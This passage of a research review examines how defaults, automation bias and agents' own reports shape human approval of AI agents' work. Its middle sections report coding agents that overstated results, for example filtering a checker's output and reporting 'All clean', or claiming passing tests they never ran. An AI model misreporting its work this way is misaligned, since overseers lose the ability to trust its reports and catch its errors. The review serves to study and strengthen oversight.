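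Researchers continue to argue over nudges in general. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) again reports that the evidence disappears after adjustment. The evidence for defaults has held up better than the evidence for most other nudges. A second team that reanalysed the data of Mertens and colleagues also put the overall average near zero, but made an exception for defaults. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a study of 78 nudges in food service, 12 of which changed the default. This was the only type that worked.

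Defaults therefore probably do often steer people, but the figure of 0.68 is much less certain. On an approval screen, a default could plausibly shift choices by anything from a few percentage points to more than thirty.

### Whether expertise protects people

Most of this research concerns shoppers, patients and employees choosing for themselves. Approvers are often engineers, lawyers or doctors making decisions in their own field, so one might hope they would correct a bad setting.

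Joe and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reviews nudges to get clinicians to discuss goals of care with patients. Across the 37 studies with usable data, nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 4.17 (95% confidence interval 2.77 to 6.26). If 20% of patients would otherwise have had the conversation, the nudges would raise that share to about 51%.

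The review covers several kinds of nudge, so it can't show how much defaults contributed. Its results vary so widely that in a new setting the odds might fall by more than half or rise more than fortyfold. None of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and nearly all the other studies had serious problems. Still, the review suggests that small changes to the setting can alter what trained people do at work.

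Expertise probably helps most where the expert already has a view. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option. A lawyer who knows that invoices must stay on file for years will immediately change "90 days", but may have no opinion on whether the deletion should include backup copies and will probably keep the agent's setting. A company could wrongly conclude from the first correction that the lawyer had considered every setting.

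### From ordinary defaults to an agent's settings

In the human studies above, a person, an institution or a fixed rule chose the default. An agent chooses a default for each case and often attaches a written argument, so approvers may give it more weight as a recommendation. They may be right to do so, because if the agent picks good thresholds, an employee who keeps them will do better than one who changes them on a hunch.

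*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares AI models with human players in a game that is fairly close to this situation. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and players lose points each time they look inside. In half of the games, the program first offers one basket as a default. The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of how much each type of prize is worth in that game, much as an agent might find the largest saving without information about which logs matter.

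Human players ended up with the default basket 88% of the time when the program offered it, and 51% of the time when it didn't. They also earned more with the offer, about 175 points instead of 161, where perfect play would earn 184. But they accepted the offer about equally often whether or not that basket was the best one, so you couldn't tell from a player's acceptance whether the default was right in that game. Each game paid only about five or six cents, so people deciding about customer records might check more carefully.

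Distrust could weaken or even reverse the effect of an agent's defaults. White and colleagues cite a study of consumers choosing product settings, in which defaults backfired among sceptical people. Merely labelling a value "chosen by the agent" may not reduce its influence, since according to *Emotion Beyond Bias* people are about as susceptible to a nudge when told about it. The label could still show the employee which values to check.

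The time an approver takes may matter too. In four experiments on charitable giving, White and colleagues found that defaults steered quick decisions and had little or no effect on slower ones. Participants in some of the experiments had only two seconds to choose. If the finding carries over to approving an agent's work, defaults should have more influence on a permission prompt answered between two other tasks than on a pull request read for half an hour. However, the first experiment involved donations of ten cents, and two earlier studies by other researchers had found that time made no difference. White and colleagues think that even the fast decisions in those studies were too slow to show the effect.

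This evidence doesn't include a direct comparison on work that an agent has prepared for approval. A company could run one cheaply by showing approvers the same deletion request with the threshold set at random to 30, 90 or 365 days, and telling them that the value came from the agent, a colleague or company policy. If the final thresholds closely followed the starting values, the approvers would be contributing little to that decision. The company could also check whether approvers who knew about the disputed invoice changed the threshold more often than those who didn't. To learn what approvers wanted before the agent suggested anything, it could leave the field blank for some of them and require them to enter a value.

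Having a model approve the work instead of a person would not remove the problem. In the basket game, several of the models that Cherep and colleagues tested took the default almost every time. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues ran 3,600 simulated shoppers on six newer models in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). The simulated shoppers kept a pre-selected product 92% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 86% of the time with extensive reasoning, compared with 50% expected by chance. Choosing between two brands of pasta is very different from deciding whether to approve a deletion, but an automated reviewer that reads the agent's proposed settings may be open to the same influence.

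## Does seeing the machine's answer first weaken human judgement?

When the employee opens the storage request, they see the agent's answer before they have considered the question themselves, and the pre-set values are only part of that answer. If they had to come up with a plan, they would probably start by asking who uses the logs, but with a finished plan on the screen, they may only ask whether it looks all right.

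Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the deletion of logs that the company needs. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the agent's request lists some risks but not the disputed invoice, the employee may check only the listed risks.

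*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran flight simulations with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually but not always right. Participants missed events that the computer failed to announce and followed its advice when other instruments contradicted it. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that both experts and novices show this automation bias, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine least carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as is normal for someone who approves an agent's requests between meetings.

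### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the recent experimental work comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in the advice and compare the doctors' answers with an accepted diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

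| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the cases in which the system's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had led all the radiologists to trust a system that then failed three times in ten, so these figures are weak evidence of how often doctors would go wrong with a real product.

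*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

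If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted difference implies a drop of about 28 points on the cases that contained them. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the difference includes both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Separating the two would have required a group that worked without AI. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that doctors who had taken it could still be misled by the AI's errors.

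In a study closer to staged work, Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A drafted reply is a default as well as advice, so doctors have a further reason to leave it alone. They may also read a message less critically than a diagnosis, though a mistake in either can hurt the patient.

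*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, offers some evidence that seeing a chatbot's assessment does not weaken doctors' judgement in everyday practice. Notes by doctors who had the chatbot's assessments were almost indistinguishable from those by doctors who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely. However, the comparison covers ordinary cases, so it could easily miss doctors trusting the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong.

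### Judging before and after the machine

Researchers test whether the order matters by comparing people who see the machine's answer at the start with people who commit to their own answer first. They usually attribute a difference to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one encounters and adjust it too little.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran such a comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if it estimated its likelihood at 60% or more.

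The flag's influence is easy to see at the threshold, because findings at 59% and 60% have nearly the same evidence behind them. At that point, the chance of reporting a finding rose by 24 percentage points among radiologists who had the AI's estimates from the start, and by 11 points among those who had judged first.

Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The results below are for findings on which experts usually agree.

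| | Saw the AI's answer at the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences and the sample were both small, so the exact break-even point is unreliable. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a bad request does 50 times as much harm as refusing a good one, judging first is better on the same figures once about 1 request in 100 is bad.

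The order made hardly any difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings when they saw the AI's answer from the start and 65% when they judged first, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings. An approver may also put more effort into checking an obviously dangerous request, but a request to remove "stale logs" doesn't look dangerous.

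Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on skin diagnoses. The doctors' accuracy generally held up when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Medical students accepted wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account of the study from the lead author's department.

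Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, got a different result with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 given special instructions. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who worked out their own answer first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

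The likely reason is that the advice was good. The AI scored 87% on its own, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so doctors who anchored on its answers mostly gained. A trial without planted errors is a poor guide for approvers, whose main job is to catch the agent's errors.

### What judging first costs

In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took 57 seconds longer on average when the doctor went first, a difference that could have been due to chance. After excluding the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues had expected judging first to slow people down but found no difference, with averages of 191 and 189 seconds per X-ray.

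Someone who approves staged work would probably need longer than these times to form an independent opinion. A radiologist has the whole X-ray on the screen and can form an opinion at once. To judge the storage question independently, the employee would have to find out what the logs contain and who needs them, which is much of the work they had delegated.

People can also anchor on their own first answer. The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion in such cases, and they found the AI less useful. If an employee writes down "keep everything for a year" and then sees a good case for 90 days, they may stick with a year simply because they have already written it down.

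The machine's answer can also be less independent if it receives the human's answer first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the system had been instructed to disregard what the doctor had written. An employee who wants a real second opinion should therefore keep their own view out of anything the agent can read until it has made its proposal.

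### Rejecting advice that was right

People often do worse with a machine's advice than the machine does alone, because they turn down some of its good advice. In the trial that led to Everett and colleagues' work, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. Everett and colleagues' system, which criticised each diagnosis and listed where doctor and AI agreed, brought gains of seven to ten points on the same cases. Doctors may therefore neglect some good advice because of how the tool presents it.

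Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes in the same people. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

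In 171 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the system was right. The doctors took the advice in 64.3% of these. In another 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 64.6% of these but switched to an incorrect one in the remaining third or so, even though they had all made a judgement before seeing the system's answer. Both rates depended heavily on how well the cited sources seemed to support the system's answer.

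It is possible to work out from these counts what the doctors could have achieved.

| How the final answer is chosen | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 70.8% |
| The doctor after seeing the system's answer | 82.6% |
| Always the system's answer | 87.5% |
| Whichever of the two is right | 94.0% |

The doctors were right and the system was wrong in 6.5% of decisions. But they would have scored higher by always accepting the system's answer, mainly because they rejected good advice in 61 cases and accepted bad advice in place of a right answer in only 17. Telling approvers to be more sceptical might therefore raise both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, and could make decisions worse overall.

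A review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (reported in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, *Confirmation Bias*). The combination did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks such as writing. It typically beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

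This evidence suggests that an employee's review may make decisions worse, because approval is a decision task and agents are now very good at many kinds of work. But in the medical experiments above, doctor and machine worked from the same case description, so such tests can't measure the value of an employee knowing something about the disputed invoice that the agent doesn't.

### People who can adjust the answer

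*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which the participants had no extra knowledge. The 292 participants, students at a technical university in Europe, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the two sources were equally accurate on average.

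When participants had to accept the estimate as it was, 66% chose the model, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it. Participants who could adjust the estimate also felt more confident in their predictions. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, though for estimates from the model the loss was too small to rule out chance.

Participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a person to catch a system's worst mistakes. When they did correct a large error, they also tended to change the estimate by less. They had only a short profile to help them tell which estimates were far off, and someone who supervises a task they understand might do much better. Still, the experiment illustrates a real risk for companies. Giving people the right to change a system's results can make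 them more willing to use it without making the results any better.

Recchia and colleagues looked at how people can improve on a machine's results without being able to judge its answers. They re-examined a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could question a language model did better on hard exam questions than either people or the model alone. In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The pattern is consistent with this, though harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

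Suppose an employee knows the answers to 40% of an agent's yes-or-no questions and would have to guess the rest. Alone, they would get 70% right. If the agent is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the employee knows and on the ones they don't, the employee can get 85% right by answering the questions they know and deferring to the agent on the rest. That is better than either would do alone, but the employee catches only 40% of the agent's errors. With this strategy, the catch rate is the share of errors that fall within what the approver already knows. If a new version of the agent stops making mistakes about invoices but still makes them about backup copies, an employee who knows only about invoices will catch none of its errors, even though the combined results have improved.

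Researching a question after seeing the machine's answer doesn't necessarily make people more accurate than the machine. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if they also had a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written.

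After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although they moved less towards those. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. They too had given an estimate before seeing the machine's answer, but this did little to protect them because they knew nothing about the subject. An employee who spends an afternoon searching for reasons to keep the logs could make the same mistake, because the only record of the invoice dispute might be in a lawyer's inbox.

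### Whether approving wears away the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in unusual situations that demand the most skill. After two years of approving the agent's clean-ups, an employee who used to manage the logs might no longer know which teams rely on them.

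Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself if developers train agents on the approvals of tired people, who accept confident, easily skimmed summaries. They present this loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for a decline in judgement is mixed. In some studies, people mistook fluent text or the presence of citations for accuracy. These mistakes happen straight away and need not involve any loss of skill. Programmers also report feeling distant from the code they have to review, and early findings suggest that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. Those brain measurements come from writing essays, not from checking an agent's work. The research they cite on skills that fade with long use of automation is more relevant. A direct test would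 follow people who approve agents' work for a year or more and measure whether they catch fewer planted cases than at the start. It would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand, since catch rates could fall simply because people get bored.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt enough, but they don't rule it out. An approver who sees hundreds of proposals and learns how they turned out might get better at spotting bad ones.

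The studies of doctors give the argument some indirect support. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and experienced doctors resisted them better than medical students. The experienced doctors presumably gained much of their experience by making diagnoses themselves. Junior staff who spend those years approving an agent's work instead may never gain it.

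## How much can an approver learn from the agent's own account?

Even an experienced approver has to start from what is on the screen, and the agent wrote most of it. In the storage case, the line "removes stale logs, tests pass" is the agent's self-report, its written account of what it did and why. To check it, the employee needs something the agent didn't write.

### Plan, log and self-report

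An agent's session leaves three records: a plan, a log and a self-report. The agent writes the plan to state what it will do, and the self-report at the end to describe what it did. The harness automatically records the log, which lists the agent's tool calls, such as the files it read and the commands it ran, and their results. The log can therefore contradict what the agent wrote.

The agent still influences the log, because it chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can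 appear alongside warnings. The log was accurate, but it didn't show whether the checker had found problems, because the agent's command had filtered out that part of the output.

### How much of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records in a public collection of 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Developers had recorded the sessions while using coding agents on their own projects, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

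One of their measures is omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log).

Omission averaged 90.6%, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The other measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. To measure it, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The score combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that the model listed. It averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

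Neither figure shows that the reports were bad. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, a four-claim report on a 59-action session omits at least 93% of the actions, however well the agent chose what to mention. A reader who correctly inferred four actions and no others would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, on recoverability. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

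Which actions a report leaves out matters much more than how many. If the storage agent looked through forty folders and mentioned none of them, the employee has probably lost nothing, unless one was called "open disputes" and knowing about it would have changed the decision. A count of omitted actions doesn't capture this difference because it treats every folder equally.

A report that leaves things out is also a weak sign of problems with the work. After statistical adjustment, omission was only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

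### Whether reports drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan with the other two records by reducing each record to a sequence of six action types. Divergence is the share of planned steps that are missing from the log or out of order. It averaged 0.36 in the 2,646 sessions that had both a recoverable plan and a log.

They then measured whether the report was closer to the plan or to the log. Their repair index is the share of the report's steps that appear, in order, in the plan, minus the share that appear, in order, in the log. Suppose the storage agent plans to read the usage figures, write a clean-up script and run the tests. It reads the figures and writes the script but never runs the tests, then reports that it wrote the script and that the tests pass. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

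The median index was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index, which runs from −1 to 1, rose as agents departed further from their plans. The fitted value was 0.77 higher for an agent that abandoned its plan completely than for one that followed it completely. Agents that change course may therefore tend to give accounts closer to what they first intended.

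But part of this trend follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains, in order, everything the report shares with the plan, so the index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the trend the definitions alone produce. The action types are also coarse, since searching a file and running the tests can both count as running a command.

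The drift is a good reason to check the log when an agent has changed course, but it doesn't show that the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say it reveals nothing about intent or the accuracy of the reported outcomes.

### How often the claims are false

The researchers tried to measure false claims. They used fixed rules to match some claims to the log and a language model to judge whether the log supported the rest. To test the model, they judged by hand 99 of the claims it had assessed, without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, but the hand coding found support for only 36%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, when chance would produce about 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

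Because the judge was so lenient, the measured rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, was too unreliable for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich to draw a conclusion from it. The omission figure is more reliable, because a lenient judge makes reports seem to cover more of the log than they do and so understates omissions.

One of the 99 claims was "All tests pass," but the agent had never run them. The session's log contained twelve actions, and the only commands were searches through the test files.

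Yang and colleagues made a firmer estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 agent reports with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they showed. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate inside companies could be quite different.

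Many of these claims contain some truth. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old one. Users only challenge mistakes they notice, so the 69% figure may not hold for all false claims.

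An agent's admission of failure seems easier to believe than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but an employee could reasonably accept "I couldn't find a retention policy" and still want to check "tests pass".

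Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the log, guided by the kinds of mistake they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The model behind the detector caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The team also labelled the test cases, so the detector may miss the same kinds of mistake that the team missed.

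### Reading the steps instead of the summary

An employee who distrusts the summary can read through what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

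In one study, participants used the ordinary display while running several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Like the 90-day threshold, the estimate and the assumption were small choices within plausible work.

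The steps on the screen were also partly the agent's own account. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

The next study tested three shorter displays. They were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it to be wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

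People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent misread a page during one of them.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full display and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

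| | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to find an error, when found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size *g* is the difference measured in standard deviations. With so few people, all three effects are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

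The new display led to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, so the gain came from accepting two more of the correct answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Other researchers have tested screens built from an independent record, which would not repeat the agent's mistakes in this way.

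### When an explanation helps

The storage agent could also explain its proposal, for example by writing that the logs are stale because nobody has opened them since March. The explanation could help the employee catch mistakes if bad decisions come with bad reasons.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Some people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

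An explanation usually supports the answer it accompanies, even when that answer is wrong. People may also trust a system more just because it gives reasons. These effects would add to automation bias, since the employee would first see the machine's answer along with a case for it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easier.

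In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its path on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In easy and medium mazes, seeing the path made no detectable difference.

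The form of the explanation mattered a good deal. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because it took too much work to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

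The two sets of results are compatible because anyone can see a line crossing a wall without trusting the AI, but it is much harder to tell whether anybody needs the logs.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, whether a person can check an explanation matters more than whether it reflects how the system reached its answer. Suppose the agent picked 90 days arbitrarily and then found a company policy that requires 90 days. If the agent cited the policy as its reason, it would misdescribe how it chose, but the employee could look up the policy and rely on it.

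Later experiments support the distinction between persuading people and helping them check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

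In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants received the full article, three passages that a search algorithm had selected from it, or a justification written by a language model. The catch and false refusal rates below are estimates from the published acceptance and accuracy figures.

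| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Selected passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI justification | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people who read the AI's justification caught only about half as many errors as the other groups. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy might well choose to show the justification.

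These participants were members of the public with little at stake, and specialists might check more carefully. People who used the passages also rejected more of the sound answers, and the full article seemed to work better for answers that combined several facts.

### Checking "removes stale logs, tests pass"

The employee can check "removes" against the command itself, which shows which files it would delete and whether it includes the backups.

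When an agent reports that "tests pass", the log can show whether it ran the tests, which ones it ran, and whether it changed the script afterwards. The claim is unsupported if the agent only searched through the test files. If the final script passed every test, the claim is true but still irrelevant to the approver's decision.

"Stale" is harder to check. The log may show that the agent only sorted the files by date, in which case "stale" just means "older than 90 days". The agent may instead have looked up when someone last opened each file, which would be better evidence. But a dispute that began yesterday could make a file important even if nobody has opened it for a year. If the agent never came across the dispute, the employee won't find it in any of the three records.

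A more useful summary might be: "Deletes customer logs older than 90 days in all regions. The final script passed its tests. I did not check retention rules or open disputes." It takes a few seconds longer to read, but the last sentence could remind the employee of the disputed invoice. Yang and colleagues recommend reports that separate what the agent has established from what it hasn't checked, though they haven't tested whether people make better decisions with them.

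## How often do people catch a harmful action at a permission prompt?

Checking a summary against the log takes minutes, but someone working with a coding agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day. Browsers and installers have long shown similar warnings and consent requests, and security researchers have measured how people respond to them.

### Evidence from older warnings

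People tend to respond less to something the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. *Trained to accept?* (2010) describes a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those agreements. People consented less often when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that they had a choice.

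Habit doesn't make people ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during everyday browsing. The table gives the share that people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
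| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about harmful software and stolen passwords were correct, so the share of people who turned back, 77% to 93%, is close to a catch rate. Warnings about a site's identity often result from a harmless setup mistake, so clicking through one can be sensible. Chrome users clicked through 82% of identity warnings about an unknown certificate issuer and 57% of those about an expired certificate, which suggests that many of them read the text.

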